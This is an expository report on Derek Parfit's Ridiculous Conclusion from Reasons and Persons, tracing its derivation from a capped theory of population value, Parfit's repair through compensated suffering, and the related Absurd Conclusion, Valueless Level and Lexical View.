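# Parfit's Ridiculous Conclusion in Population Ethics

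## What the Ridiculous Conclusion says and where Parfit states it

The Ridiculous Conclusion is a claim in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. According to the conclusion, a population of ten billion people who live about as well as the average person does now would be better than some far larger population whose members all have much better lives, because each of those better lives would include some intense suffering. The British philosopher Derek Parfit derived the claim from a theory about the value of populations in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He did not believe it and immediately set about changing the theory.

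The passage is on page 407, in section 138, "The Sum of Suffering". This section is in chapter 18, "The Absurd Conclusion", in Part Four of the book, "Future Generations". The four chapters of Part Four are named after problems: the Non-Identity Problem, the Repugnant Conclusion, the Absurd Conclusion and the Mere Addition Paradox. The Ridiculous Conclusion has no chapter or section of its own. Parfit states it, explains it in two paragraphs, and is asking how to avoid it by the bottom of the same page.

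### Quality, quantity and Theory X

Here, a life is worth living if its good features outweigh its bad ones for the person who lives it. Quality of life is how well a life goes for that person. Quantity is the total amount of happiness across all the lives in some period or, for those who think that more than happiness matters, "the amount of whatever makes life worth living". Because quantity also depends on how many people live, it can rise while quality falls. Parfit compares quantity to milk in bottles. Two bottles that are each a little more than half full hold more than one full bottle, and the greatest mass of milk might be in a heap of bottles with a single drop in each.

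When Parfit calls one outcome better than another, he is not judging anyone's conduct. It would be better, in his sense, if fewer people had some crippling illness, or if the Lisbon earthquake had never happened. He also allows that one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for any particular person.

He needs that last point for his larger project in Part Four, which is to find what he calls Theory X. Theory X would be the best theory of beneficence, the part of morality concerned with people's well-being. It would have acceptable implications in every choice, including choices that affect who will exist and how many people will exist. Parfit wants two things from it in particular.

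One is a solution to the Non-Identity Problem. Any large social policy changes when people conceive children, and therefore which children come to exist. As a result, Jefferson McMahan explains in *Problems of Population Theory* (1981), after several generations there may be nobody alive who would have existed without the policy. If the policy leaves behind a poorer world, its people cannot complain that the policy made them worse off, provided their lives are worth living. Yet the outcome still seems worse than the one in which other people would have lived better.

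Parfit also wants a way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that, for any population of ten billion people or more, "all with a very high quality of life", we can imagine some much larger population that would be better, if other things are equal, although its members have lives "barely worth living". It follows from the Total Principle, on which the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of what makes life worth living. Each barely worthwhile life adds a little to the sum, so enough of them add more than any fixed number of excellent lives.

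Parfit considers two simple theories and finds both too extreme. The Total Principle gives value only to quantity. The Average Principle, on which the best outcome is the one where lives go best on average, gives value only to quality. The Average Principle meets both of his aims, but it also implies that a history in which only Adam and Eve ever lived, very happily, would be better than one in which millions of people had lives almost as good. So he tries a theory in between, which this report calls the capped theory. On this theory, quality always has value, and the value of quantity has an upper limit in any period. In section 138 he adds to the theory that the badness of suffering has no limit. Before this addition, he thinks the theory "might be a simplified version of X". He then asks whether the theory is defensible and answers, "Not in its present form."

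### The wording

Parfit's statement of the Ridiculous Conclusion is two sentences long, and most of its phrases matter to the argument.

The Ridiculous Conclusion begins "If there were ten billion people living". Parfit uses the same figure when he states the Repugnant Conclusion in section 131, and he explains why in section 137. The world held several billion people in the early 1980s. Parfit expects most people who think extra quantity counts for less as numbers grow to agree that, in a population of that size, extra quantity has practically stopped counting. He can therefore treat the value of quantity as having reached its limit at ten billion people, though his argument doesn't depend on that exact number.

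All ten billion people in the smaller population have a quality of life "about that of the average quality" found among people alive today. They are neither miserable nor especially fortunate. They are also all equally well off, which simplifies the case, since any real population would contain inequality. Presumably their lives contain some suffering, as average lives do, but Parfit does not say how much.

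Parfit then states the comparison: "there must be some much larger imaginable population whose existence would be worse". He claims that a larger and happier population would be worse than ours beyond a certain size, which he does not specify. Because he says "some", the claim does not cover every such population, and twelve billion people with much better lives might well be an improvement.

The word "imaginable" shows that this is a test case and not a forecast. To make room for so many people, Parfit supposes that most of them live on Earth-like planets that have drifted into the Solar System. This is fanciful, but he had already defended using such cases in his discussion of the Repugnant Conclusion. There he distinguishes between a deep impossibility, which would require a major change in the laws of nature, and a merely technical one, where the obstacle is something like a shortage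 of resources. His example of a deep impossibility is Robert Nozick's Utility Monster, a being who gets more out of every resource than everyone else loses. We cannot imagine its life, which would have to be millions of times as good as any we know. But we can imagine a life barely worth living, and then suppose that there are very many such lives. The same defence is available here, since we can imagine a very good life that includes a period of agony, and then suppose that very many people have such lives.

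The conclusion owes its name to the clause "all of its members would have a very much higher quality of life". The word "all" is important. If Parfit had written "most", or had referred to the average, a reader could explain the verdict by pointing to the people at the bottom. The Absurd Conclusion, which he reaches a few pages later, does include such people, since one person in every ten billion has a life that is not worth living. In the Ridiculous Conclusion, nobody is made worse off for the sake of anybody else's happiness, and every member of the larger population is far better off than every member of the smaller one.

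The second sentence gives the reason for this verdict, which is that each of the better lives would contain "some intense suffering". Parfit adds in the next paragraph that these lives are still "well worth living", since the happiness and other good things in each greatly outweigh the suffering.

This wording requires only that the larger population contain more suffering in total, which is possible even if each person in it suffers less than we do. Suppose that each of the ten billion people spends a year of life in intense pain, while each person in the larger population spends a single day in pain of the same intensity. The larger population contains more total suffering once it is more than 365 times as large, or over 3.65 trillion people. Each of them would have a much better life than ours, with much less pain.

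### The Repugnant Conclusion in reverse

The two conclusions have a similar form and opposite verdicts.

| | Repugnant Conclusion | Ridiculous Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller population | Ten billion people or more, all with a very high quality of life | Ten billion people, all at about today's average quality |
| Larger population | Lives barely worth living | A very much higher quality of life, with some intense suffering in each life |
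| Verdict | The larger population is better | The larger population is worse |
| What the numbers add up | Small amounts of what makes life worth living | Suffering |

The Repugnant Conclusion ranks a larger population above a smaller one even though its members live worse, while the Ridiculous Conclusion ranks a larger population below a smaller one even though its members live better. In both cases, a sum over a huge number of lives overrides how well each life goes. Parfit asks us to imagine the lives in the repugnant case as drab, with very little happiness in them. The lives in the ridiculous case are rich and have plenty of happiness, but on the capped theory the happiness of extra people no longer adds value to the outcome, while their suffering still counts against it.

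Parfit does not argue that the Ridiculous Conclusion is false. He expects the reader to see it, which seems fair, since in his case more people exist and every one of them has a far better life. He hints at how badly he thought of it when he discusses the Absurd Conclusion, where he uses "ridiculous" as the harsher word: "This conclusion may not be ridiculous. But the absurdity is not much less."

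The Total Principle, which leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, does not lead to the Ridiculous Conclusion, because it ranks the larger population as better. Suppose the ten billion people are each at level 10, for a total of 100 billion units of well-being. Suppose the larger population has a trillion members, each with 60 units of good things and 10 units of suffering, and so each at level 50. Their total is 50 trillion. The Total Principle subtracts all the suffering, but each extra life still adds 50 units to the sum, so adding more such lives makes the outcome better. The Average Principle also favours the larger population, since 50 is more than 10. The Ridiculous Conclusion therefore follows from the moderate theory between these two principles, both of which Parfit found too extreme.

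Parfit does not direct the Ridiculous Conclusion at the Lexical View either, since that view sets no limit on the value of quantity. On the Lexical View, no number of mediocre lives could have as much value as one blissful life. Parfit introduces it in section 140, after he has abandoned such a limit and needs another way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

### Where the argument came from, and what became of the name

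In an endnote to his statement of the conclusion, Parfit writes that he is developing an argument by the philosopher R. I. Sikora. The argument appears in Sikora's *Is it wrong to prevent the existence of future generations?* (1978), a chapter in a collection he edited with Brian Barry. McMahan sets out the reasoning in a review of the collection. If we add any large group of people to the world, some of them will almost certainly have wretched lives, and this counts against adding the group. Unless the happy lives in the group count in its favour, it would be wrong, other things being equal, to add any large group. Sikora thought this absurd, so he concluded that creating happy people has positive value. He took this to support the view that the total amount of well-being is what matters.

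McMahan was not fully persuaded. He argued that other things are seldom equal in practice, since people want children, and that this desire may be enough to offset the badness of a few wretched lives. But he granted that the argument presents a challenge, and in a footnote he gave a variant much closer to the Ridiculous Conclusion. Any child will have some suffering in its life, and this counts against conceiving the child. Unless the child's happiness has positive value that can cancel out the suffering, it must be wrong, other things being equal, to have any child at all. Like Parfit's version, this variant places suffering in every life, including the good ones, rather than only in a few wretched lives. Parfit's version differs in that it compares whole populations and tests a theory that does give some value to happiness, up to a limit. It is unclear who first placed the suffering in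 every life. McMahan acknowledges having learned from Parfit's unpublished work, and Parfit says the same of McMahan's.

The wording of the conclusion has not changed since 1984. The publisher issued a corrected paperback in 1986 and a reprint with further corrections in 1987. Parfit added notes listing the substantive changes, none of which is on page 407. Near the definition, the printings differ only in small stylistic edits. For instance, Parfit first wrote that the positive value of quantity "has reached its limit", and later that it "has already reached its limit". The conclusion is on page 407 in all of these printings.

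The later printing also has a new endnote to chapter 19, which directs readers to Parfit's essay *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986) for "some further thoughts". The essay summarises much of his earlier discussion and restates the Repugnant Conclusion, again using ten billion people as the example. It contains nothing more on the Ridiculous Conclusion, and the name appears neither there nor in the reprint (Parfit 2004).

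The Ridiculous Conclusion would have had little relevance to the essay anyway. Parfit proposes a view there that he calls Perfectionism, on which a change can be for the worse if it destroys one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, even when it brings a great net benefit to the people it affects. He sees that great suffering is a problem for this view, because preventing it surely matters more than the view seems to allow. But he sets the problem aside as "irrelevant here" because, he says, we can assume that the populations being compared are free of great suffering. That assumption also rules out the Ridiculous Conclusion, which arises only where there is intense suffering. Parfit never elaborated on the conclusion in his other published work, and philosophers have since paid it little attention.

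## How to derive the conclusion

Parfit derives the Ridiculous Conclusion from the capped theory's three premises: the value of quality, the limit on the value of quantity, and the unlimited badness of suffering. Each looks reasonable on its own, and Parfit has a reason for each.

### The value of quality

The claim about quality, which Parfit calls the Two-Level Quality View, is that it is bad if everyone who lives is worse off than everyone who would have lived instead. This claim is weak because it only identifies a bad feature of an outcome, which a good feature, such as a larger sum of happiness, might still outweigh. For that reason, Parfit expects most people to accept it. The view reflects the belief that a given sum of happiness is worth less when more people share it and each has less. It also helps with the Non-Identity Problem, because it compares how well people live in two outcomes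 whether or not they are the same people.

The Two-Level Quality View covers few real choices, because in nearly all of them some people in the worse-off population live better than some people in the better-off one. Parfit suspects that many believers in the Average Principle began with this view and then, "rashly", changed "all" to "on average". But the view does apply to the Ridiculous Conclusion, where quality of life in the two populations does not overlap, and it favours the larger population.

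This kind of value depends on how well people live, not on how many people there are. A hundred billion people have no more of it than ten billion people at the same level of well-being.

### The limit on quantity

Parfit limits the value of quantity to block the Repugnant Conclusion. Under this part of his theory, which he calls the Limited Quantity View, it is bad if there is less happiness than there might have been, unless the smaller sum is already above a certain limit. Beyond that limit, more happiness in more lives adds no value.

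To avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, it is not enough for each extra life to add less value than the one before. Parfit gives two series to show why. Suppose that successive lives add 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The third and fourth terms together come to more than a half, and so do the next four, the next eight, and so on without end. The sum therefore passes every number eventually, although it grows slowly and takes 12,367 lives to pass 10. A theory on which lives lose value at this rate still implies the Repugnant Conclusion, but with a much bigger population.

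Now suppose that successive lives add 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each life after the first adds half of the remaining difference between the sum and 2. After ten lives the sum is about 1.998. Although every life adds something, the sum only approaches its limit of 2, which no finite number of lives can reach.

Parfit thinks it more plausible that the value of quantity approaches a limit gradually than that it stops rising suddenly, and that the limit should be higher when people's lives are better. He uses a single fixed limit because the difference has almost no practical significance at ten billion people. The Ridiculous Conclusion does not result from this simplification, because the value of the better-off population's quantity stays finite even if its limit is higher and the value keeps rising towards it.

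The limit raises a problem unrelated to suffering. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, objects to theories on which a life adds less value the more people there already are, because they make the value of a new life depend on people who have no contact with it. If such a theory covers all of history, the value of having a child now depends partly on how many ancient Egyptians there were. If it covers only one period, as the capped theory does, the value depends on the size of some remote society in the same period. A happy child on Earth might add no value through quantity because distant planets already have enough people to reach the limit. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, returned to theories with a gradual decline towards a limit, which he called Diminishing Value Views, and judged them "open to strong objections".

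### The badness of suffering

Parfit argues that the theory must also count the sum of suffering. He supports this with a thought experiment called the Two Hells, which compares two ways human history might end. In Hell One, the last generation is ten innocent people who each suffer great agony for fifty years. In Hell Two, it is ten million innocent people who each suffer equally great agony for one day less. All of these lives are much worse than nothing.

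If only quality mattered, Hell One would be worse, since each of its ten people suffers for a day longer than anyone in Hell Two. That day is less than 0.01 per cent of the time each person suffers. But the total is 500 years of agony in Hell One and almost 500 million years in Hell Two. A person certain to end up in one of the two Hells would choose Hell Two, to suffer for one day less. But Parfit denies that Satan would be acting less badly if he created Hell Two. The sum of suffering must therefore count for something in addition to quality.

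Anyone who denies this must accept what Parfit calls the Limited Suffering Principle, on which additional suffering is bad only until the total reaches some limit. The principle mirrors the limit on quantity, and Parfit finds it "much more implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion". Above the limit, it would be "not bad at all" if more people had to endure the most extreme agony. Parfit holds instead that an extra person's agony is always equally bad, however many others are in agony.

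The point about extra people is a better argument against a limit than the Two Hells are. Someone could agree that Hell Two is worse and still set a limit at, say, ten trillion people in agony. But wherever the limit is, it is very hard to believe that the next person's agony would not matter.

Parfit's claim is also stronger than he needs. Even if the badness of each extra person's suffering declined slowly, as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total would still grow without limit. The Ridiculous Conclusion would still follow, though only for a vastly larger population.

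### The derivation

The larger population in the Ridiculous Conclusion has the advantage in quality. Neither population has an advantage in quantity, because both have reached the limit.

If we now add more people to the larger population at the same quality of life, the advantage in quality stays the same and the extra happiness adds nothing. But each new life brings some suffering, which makes the outcome worse. However great the advantage in quality, the total badness of the suffering must eventually outweigh it. Parfit states the principle in his discussion of the Absurd Conclusion: "Badness that could be unlimited must be able to outweigh limited goodness."

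We need to fix how well these people live before we decide how many of them there are, because if quality rose with every increase in numbers, its value might keep pace with the suffering. But if quality is fixed at any level, however high, and a life at that level includes a certain amount of intense suffering, a large enough population at that level will be worse than ours.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that quality counts for 50 in the population of ten billion and for 100 in the better-off population. Both have reached the limit on quantity, set here at 100. Suffering subtracts 1 for every billion lives.

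| Population | Quality | Quantity | Suffering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion, living as people do now | 50 | 100 | −10 | 140 |
| 10 billion, much better off | 100 | 100 | −10 | 190 |
| 60 billion, much better off | 100 | 100 | −60 | 140 |
| 100 billion, much better off | 100 | 100 | −100 | 100 |
| 200 billion, much better off | 100 | 100 | −200 | 0 |
| 300 billion, much better off | 100 | 100 | −300 | −100 |

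A better-off population of N billion scores 200 − N. Once N passes 60, this population is worse than the one of ten billion people living as we do now. Once N passes 200, its score is negative. If an empty world scores zero, it would then be better if nobody existed, even though everyone in the population has a life well worth living.

The better-off people might suffer much less than we do. If each of them has only a tenth of the suffering, their score is 200 − N/10, and the point at which they become worse than the ten billion moves from 60 billion people to 600 billion. It does not vanish. In general, the larger population is worse once

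N > (G + S) / t

where G is the gain in quality, S is the badness of the suffering in the smaller population, and t is the badness of the suffering in each billion lives of the larger one. In the original example this is (50 + 10) / 1. Better lives increase G and milder suffering reduces t, and both raise the threshold. But as long as G is finite and t is above zero, there is a threshold.

Suppose also that the ten billion people would exist in either case. In the larger population they are much better off, and 60 billion other people join them. The total is 130 for these 70 billion people and 140 for the original outcome, so the capped theory ranks the larger population as worse. This contradicts Huemer's Benign Addition Principle, according to which an outcome is better if everyone already there gains and the only people added have lives worth living. Huemer uses the principle as an axiom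 in an argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, and he notes that it is the premise his opponents most often reject. But the people added in his example have lives barely worth living, while here they live far better than we do, so it is much harder to see why adding them would make things worse.

### What happens without each premise

If we remove the value of quality from the example, the smaller population scores 90 and the larger one scores 100 − N, which is lower once N exceeds 10. The quality premise therefore makes the Ridiculous Conclusion harder to reach, by raising the threshold from 10 billion people to 60 billion. Parfit still needs the premise because, without it, ten billion average lives and ten billion excellent ones would both score 90 if they contained the same amount of suffering.

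Removing the limit on quantity avoids the Ridiculous Conclusion but brings back the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose that every billion better-off people add 20 for quantity. Their total is then 100 + 20N − N, or 100 + 19N, which rises with every addition. The total rises because each life's happiness counts for more than its suffering, so it may not rise under theories that give suffering enough extra weight.

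A limit on the badness of suffering avoids the Ridiculous Conclusion only if the limit is low enough. If suffering could never subtract more than 50, the larger population would never score below 150, and it would always be better than the smaller one. But if the limit were 70, the larger population's score would fall as low as 130, and the Ridiculous Conclusion would follow. In this example the limit can be at most 60, the sum of the gain in quality and the badness of the suffering in the smaller population. Extra suffering must therefore stop mattering before it can outweigh the difference between average lives and excellent ones.

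### Suffering in good lives

Parfit's argument also assumes, without listing it as a separate premise, that the suffering in a life is a bad feature of the outcome even when the happiness in the same life greatly outweighs it. That suffering has already reduced the life's quality. It has also reduced quantity, which in the Limited Quantity View is a net sum of happiness. The capped theory then subtracts the suffering again, with nothing to offset it.

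If the good things in each life instead cancelled its suffering before we added anything up, the better-off people would contribute no badness. Their score would be 200 however many of them there were, and there would be no threshold.

The Two Hells do not support the assumption, because nobody in either Hell has a life worth living. The familiar thought that one person's happiness cannot make up for another person's agony does not support it either, because in the Ridiculous Conclusion the happiness and the agony belong to the same person.

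Sikora, whose argument Parfit was developing, did not need this assumption, because the wretched lives in his argument contain too little happiness to outweigh their suffering. He was also attacking a simpler view, that extra happy people never make the outcome better. The capped theory gives value to extra happy lives, but only up to a limit. Beyond that limit, extra happy lives add no value on either view, so Parfit could use much the same argument against the capped theory.

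Parfit puts suffering into every life and also gives the larger population a much higher quality of life. This advantage is why his conclusion is about "some much larger" population and not every large addition. His version also avoids McMahan's objection about people's desire for children, because his comparison already counts whatever parents gain from having children as part of their quality of life.

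McMahan's variant, about the suffering in a single child's life, adds a further step. He argues that if the child's happiness can cancel out the child's suffering, it should also count as a reason for having the child. That would be a reason to abandon the limit on quantity altogether. But this step is open to doubt, because happiness might make up for the suffering in a life without making the outcome any better, much as paying off a debt does not leave anyone with savings. Parfit develops this possibility to try to avoid the Ridiculous Conclusion.

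## How Parfit avoids the conclusion, and what the repair costs

Parfit avoids the Ridiculous Conclusion by changing which suffering the capped theory counts. He keeps the limit on the value of quantity and still sets no limit on the badness of suffering. But he now distinguishes compensated suffering, which occurs in lives worth living, from uncompensated suffering, which occurs in lives not worth living.

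For Parfit, more uncompensated suffering is always bad, and one more wretched life is equally bad no matter how many other people are happy. He supports this in an endnote by appealing to the separateness of persons, the idea that nothing that happens in other people's lives can make up for the suffering in a wretched life.

Parfit cannot say that compensated suffering is not bad, because it is plainly bad when someone who has lived well begins to suffer intensely near the end of life. So he distinguishes two ways in which there could be more compensated suffering. People who are already alive might suffer more, or there might be extra people whose lives are worth living but include some suffering. He holds that only the first is bad. In the Ridiculous Conclusion, the suffering comes with extra lives that are well worth living, so on his view it no longer counts against the larger population.

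In the earlier numerical example, this removes the column for suffering, so the ten billion people living as people do now score 150, and the better-off population scores 200 whatever its size.

Suffering in existing lives still counts, but it cannot restore the threshold. Suppose that the original ten billion people also belong to the larger population, where their lives are much better but each of them suffers twice as much. Their additional suffering subtracts 10, which leaves 190. The subtraction stays at 10 however many others join them, because there are only ten billion original people.

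### Personal value and moral value

Parfit answers two objections to this repair. One is that if the suffering in the extra lives is not bad, he must explain why it would have been better if those lives had not contained it. He replies that the quality of life would then have been even higher.

This reply works for the population Parfit imagines. Everyone in it suffers, so without the suffering everyone would be better off, and the Two-Level Quality View applies. The reply works less well for one person among billions, because relieving that person's pain does not make everyone in one outcome better off than everyone in the other, and so the view does not cover the case. Parfit needs a broader principle about quality, and he grants that he has not found one.

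The other objection is that the repair implicitly counts value above the limit. If the suffering in an extra life does not make the outcome worse, presumably the good things in that life outweigh it. But on the capped theory, extra happiness has no value once quantity has reached its limit.

Parfit replies by distinguishing a life's personal value, which is its value to the person who lives it, from its moral value, which is what it contributes to the outcome. Each extra life has positive personal value because its happiness outweighs its suffering, but it does not follow that the life makes the outcome better. The suffering does not make the outcome worse either, because the same person's happiness makes up for it.

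### Cancelling suffering without adding value

This reply assumes that happiness can cancel suffering without making the outcome better. McMahan's *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist* (2009) examines a similar assumption about having children. Most people believe that the prospect of a miserable life is a reason not to have a child, but they don't believe that the prospect of a happy life is alone a reason to have one. McMahan named this pair of beliefs the Asymmetry in 1981.

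If happiness counted for nothing, the suffering in a child's life would always count against having the child, as in McMahan's earlier variant of Sikora's argument. McMahan argues that to avoid this result, defenders of the Asymmetry must let the good things in a life cancel the bad things in it. He distinguishes this cancelling function from a reason-giving function, which would make the good things a reason to create the life. The Asymmetry requires that good things have only the cancelling function in decisions about procreation. McMahan finds this "strikingly ad hoc", and he says in a note that there may be reasons to doubt that the distinction is coherent.

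Parfit is concerned with the value of outcomes, not with reasons for having children, but he needs much the same distinction. He can at least state a consistent rule that first sets each person's happiness against that person's own suffering, then adds up the lives that come out positive, up to the limit, and finally subtracts the lives that come out negative, with no limit. Happiness cancels suffering in the first step and adds value only in the second, so it can still cancel suffering after the limit has been reached. The order of the steps is not arbitrary, because a person's own happiness can compensate for that person's suffering in a way that a stranger's cannot.

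A harder problem appears when we compare three outcomes for a large population. In the first, we add nobody. In the second, we add one person whose life is very good but includes a year of pain. In the third, we add the same person without the pain. On the repaired theory, neither addition makes the outcome better or worse, yet the third outcome is better than the second. If "neither better nor worse" meant "exactly as good", the second and third outcomes would each be exactly as good as the first, and so as good as each other. The repair therefore requires a looser relation than exact equality between adding a person and not adding one.

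Bader offers such a relation in *The asymmetry*. He holds that we cannot compare a person's existence with their non-existence, but we can compare longer and shorter versions of a life. If a life would be miserable from start to finish, a shorter version would always be better. Someone committed to shortening the life whenever that made it better would never let it begin, which gives us a reason not to create it. We have no such reason against creating a happy life, but that does not give us a reason to create one. Happiness can therefore remove an objection to creating a life without making it better that the life exists.

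Parfit could not simply adopt this account, because Bader rules out comparisons between populations of different sizes. Parfit makes such comparisons throughout his argument, including one between the ten people in Hell One and the ten million in Hell Two.

It is also unclear how much suffering a given amount of happiness can cancel. McMahan notes that most people think it wrong to harm someone, without consent, as a means of giving that person an equal benefit. This suggests that a good may cancel only a smaller bad. The Ridiculous Conclusion would return only if this discount were severe. In a life with 60 units of good things and 10 of suffering, the suffering is fully cancelled as long as each unit of good cancels at least a sixth of a unit of suffering. But this discount might make lives barely worth living count against an outcome.

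McMahan thinks David Benatar's book *Better Never to Have Been* contains the implicit view that good things do not cancel out any bad things, though Benatar denies that his case against procreation depends on this view.

McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, holds that good things in a new life can both offset the bad things in it and provide a reason to create it, although this reason is weaker than the reason not to create an equally bad life. He concedes that his view may imply a "Sadistic Conclusion", on which creating some number of people whose lives are barely worth living would be worse than creating one person whose life is not worth living.

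### The Absurd Conclusion

On the repaired theory, happiness cancels suffering only within a single life, and a wretched life still counts in full. Parfit now imagines a population in which nearly everyone lives far better than we do, but one person in every ten billion has a disease that causes suffering and makes life not worth living. That person might be a child who never develops and dies after a few years of pain, or an adult with a distressing lifelong mental illness. Nobody inflicts the suffering, and other people do what they can to relieve it.

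Because wretched lives are so rare, this population could be many times larger than ours and still contain fewer of them. It would then clearly be better than ours. But as it grows, the wretched lives must eventually outweigh its limited good features, just as suffering did in the Ridiculous Conclusion. It would then be better if nobody existed during that period.

We might reply that an empty century would be worse overall, because no later generations would exist. Parfit answers by imagining a future that always has a population of this kind. Each century would be bad in itself, so it would be better if there were no future people.

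The theory also makes the value of these lives depend on when people live them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the good in any century can count for at most 100, and that a group of ten billion people reaches this limit. Each group includes one wretched life, which counts for −1. We can arrange a thousand such groups in different ways.

| Arrangement | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
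| One group in each of 1,000 centuries | 100,000 | −1,000 | 99,000 |
| Ten groups in each of 100 centuries | 10,000 | −1,000 | 9,000 |
| All 1,000 groups in one century | 100 | −1,000 | −900 |

The lives are the same in every row, but the theory implies that the first arrangement is very good and the last is very bad. This is the Absurd Conclusion, and Parfit writes, "I cannot believe this conclusion." He considers whether inequality could explain the difference, since inequality within one generation may be worse than inequality between generations. But in both outcomes, one person in each ten billion is much worse off than the rest, so he takes the inequality to be the same.

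If the limit applied to all of history instead of to each century, timing would not matter, and all three arrangements would score −900. But Beard and Kaczmarek point out in *On Theory X and What Matters Most* that this leads to what they call Another Absurd Conclusion. In the example, one group alone scores 99. Adding a second, identical group lowers the total to 98, and the hundred-and-first group takes it below zero. It might be good that there is life on Earth, but bad if many other planets also had life, even if lives there went no worse than lives here.

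Parfit thinks the conclusion arises because goodness is limited while badness is not. He cannot accept a limit on the badness of uncompensated suffering, so he removes the limit on the value of quantity. Each group in the example then adds 99 to the total wherever and whenever it lives, so every arrangement scores 99,000. But without the limit, nothing blocks the Repugnant Conclusion, so Parfit considers two replacements for it.

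### The Valueless Level

One option is to say that quantity has value only in lives above a certain quality, which Parfit calls the Valueless Level. A life below this level may be worth living, and so have personal value, but its existence does not make the outcome better. There is no limit to the value that extra lives above the level can add.

The change can be gradual. In Parfit's version, a life of very high quality contributes its full personal value to the outcome. Below some point on the scale, lives contribute less than their personal value, and the gap widens as quality falls until the contribution reaches zero at the Valueless Level. A life just above that level therefore adds very little.

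Parfit holds that lives below the Valueless Level have no value, but that it is still better if people below it live better. He says these claims are consistent because the first is about the value of adding people and the second is about quality, which always matters. The view still needs his repair. Suppose everyone in both populations in the Ridiculous Conclusion lives below the Valueless Level. Extra lives would add nothing good, so if the suffering in each one counted, a large enough population would again be worse, even though everyone in it lived much better.

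The Valueless Level has two awkward implications, which Parfit labels (A) and (R). In (A), a future always contains an enormous number of people. For every wretched life, there are ten billion lives that are worth living but just below the Valueless Level. This future would be worse than one with no people, because the ten billion lives add nothing to offset the wretched one. An empty future might involve some loss of quality, but the badness of that loss is limited.

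According to (R), for any ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members live barely above the Valueless Level. This follows because quantity has unlimited value above that level, so enough of it can make up for any loss of quality that still leaves people above the level.

The two implications are in tension. Suppose we measure quality of life on a scale where life stops being worth living at 0 and is excellent at 95.

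| Valueless Level | What (A) implies | What (R) implies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Enough groups of ten billion people at level 4, each with one wretched life, are worse than nobody | Enough people at level 6 are better than ten billion at level 95 |
| 60 | Enough groups of ten billion people at level 59, each with one wretched life, are worse than nobody | Enough people at level 61 are better than ten billion at level 95 |

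If the level is 5, (A) is fairly easy to accept because the lives in it are barely worth living, but (R) is almost the Repugnant Conclusion. If the level is 60, (R) is much less troubling because people at 61 live well, but (A) implies that ten billion good lives cannot make up for one wretched life. Both implications concern lives right next to the level, so moving it makes one more plausible and the other less so.

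### The Lexical View

The other replacement is the Lexical View, which ranks one Blissful life above any number of Mediocre ones, though every extra life worth living still makes the outcome better. Parfit compares this view to Cardinal Newman's, that no amount of pain could be as bad as the least sin. He finds such rankings more plausible between things of very different kinds. For example, we might believe that no number of oysters' lives could be as good as the life of Socrates. But to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, we would have to rank human lives against each other in this way.

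The Lexical View does not avoid (A) or (R). It only replaces the Valueless Level with the Mediocre Level, below which lives count as Mediocre. As Parfit explains in endnote 40, ten billion Mediocre lives have less value than one Blissful life. In his view, one wretched life more than outweighs a Blissful life, so it must also outweigh the ten billion Mediocre lives.

The argument does not require a few years of misery to be as bad as a long Blissful life is good. Suppose it takes a thousand wretched lives to outweigh one Blissful life. A future with more than a thousand groups contains at least that many wretched lives, while all its Mediocre lives together are worth less than one Blissful life. The future is therefore worse than nothing, as in (A).

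The variant of (R) follows because the Lexical View blocks trade-offs only between Blissful lives and Mediocre ones. Above the Mediocre Level, enough extra people can make up for any loss of quality. This creates a sharp break at that level. Some finite number of lives just above it would be better than ten billion Blissful lives, but no number of lives just below it would be better than even one Blissful life. The Valueless Level avoids this break because the value of extra lives falls gradually to zero.

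Parfit does not choose between the two views in this chapter. He judges (A) and (R) less absurd and less repugnant than the conclusions they replace, but still implausible, and says that he has "not wholly solved this problem".

### Parfit's later view

Three decades later, in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit defended a form of the lexical approach. Beard and Kaczmarek trace this development through his published and unpublished work. On what he called the Simple View, anyone's existence is good in itself if their life is worth living, and the combined value of such lives has no upper limit. This view rules out the limit on quantity and the Valueless Level, and it avoids the Absurd Conclusion.

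To avoid the Repugnant Conclusion as well, Parfit added the Imprecise Lexical View. On this view, the existence of many people with a high quality of life is better than the existence of any number of people whose lives are worth living but in certain ways much less good. Parfit thought that those less good lives might lack the best things in life, such as art, science and deep love. He also held that very different goods can be compared only imprecisely. For instance, five minutes of ecstasy could not be exactly 7.6 times better than ten hours of amusement.

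This imprecision gives Parfit a way to resist (R). On his 1984 view, a large enough gain in numbers could always make up for a loss of quality above the Mediocre Level. On his later view, even a slight loss among the best lives may leave two outcomes imprecisely equal. In one of his examples, the first outcome has a group of people at level 101 and a million times as many at level 95. In the second, the same number of people all live at level 99. The second outcome has more well-being, more equally shared, yet Parfit denies that it is better. He admits that this is hard to believe, but finds the Repugnant Conclusion harder.

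Imprecision helps less with (A). If enough of the best lives are better than any number of lesser ones, and enough wretched lives outweigh those best lives, then a future of lesser lives with rare wretched ones can still be worse than nothing.

Beard and Kaczmarek argue that Parfit's later principles can together meet all the requirements he set for Theory X, but they leave the weight of suffering for further work. In one unpublished draft, Parfit considered the claim that creating a bad life does more harm than creating an equally good one does good. He may not have accepted this claim, and it would make (A) harder to avoid, since fewer wretched lives would be enough to outweigh the best ones. Beard and Kaczmarek also suggest, in a note, that a version of the Ridiculous Conclusion might return if only the best things in life determined its quality.

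## How to test whether another theory implies it

Parfit reached the Ridiculous Conclusion by limiting the value of quantity. But some theories imply it without any such limit, and some theories with a limit don't imply it. We can test a theory by asking three questions:

1. Does suffering inside a good life count against an outcome separately from that life's overall value?
2. If it does, can the good things in the same life morally outweigh it?
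3. Does the answer change as the population grows?

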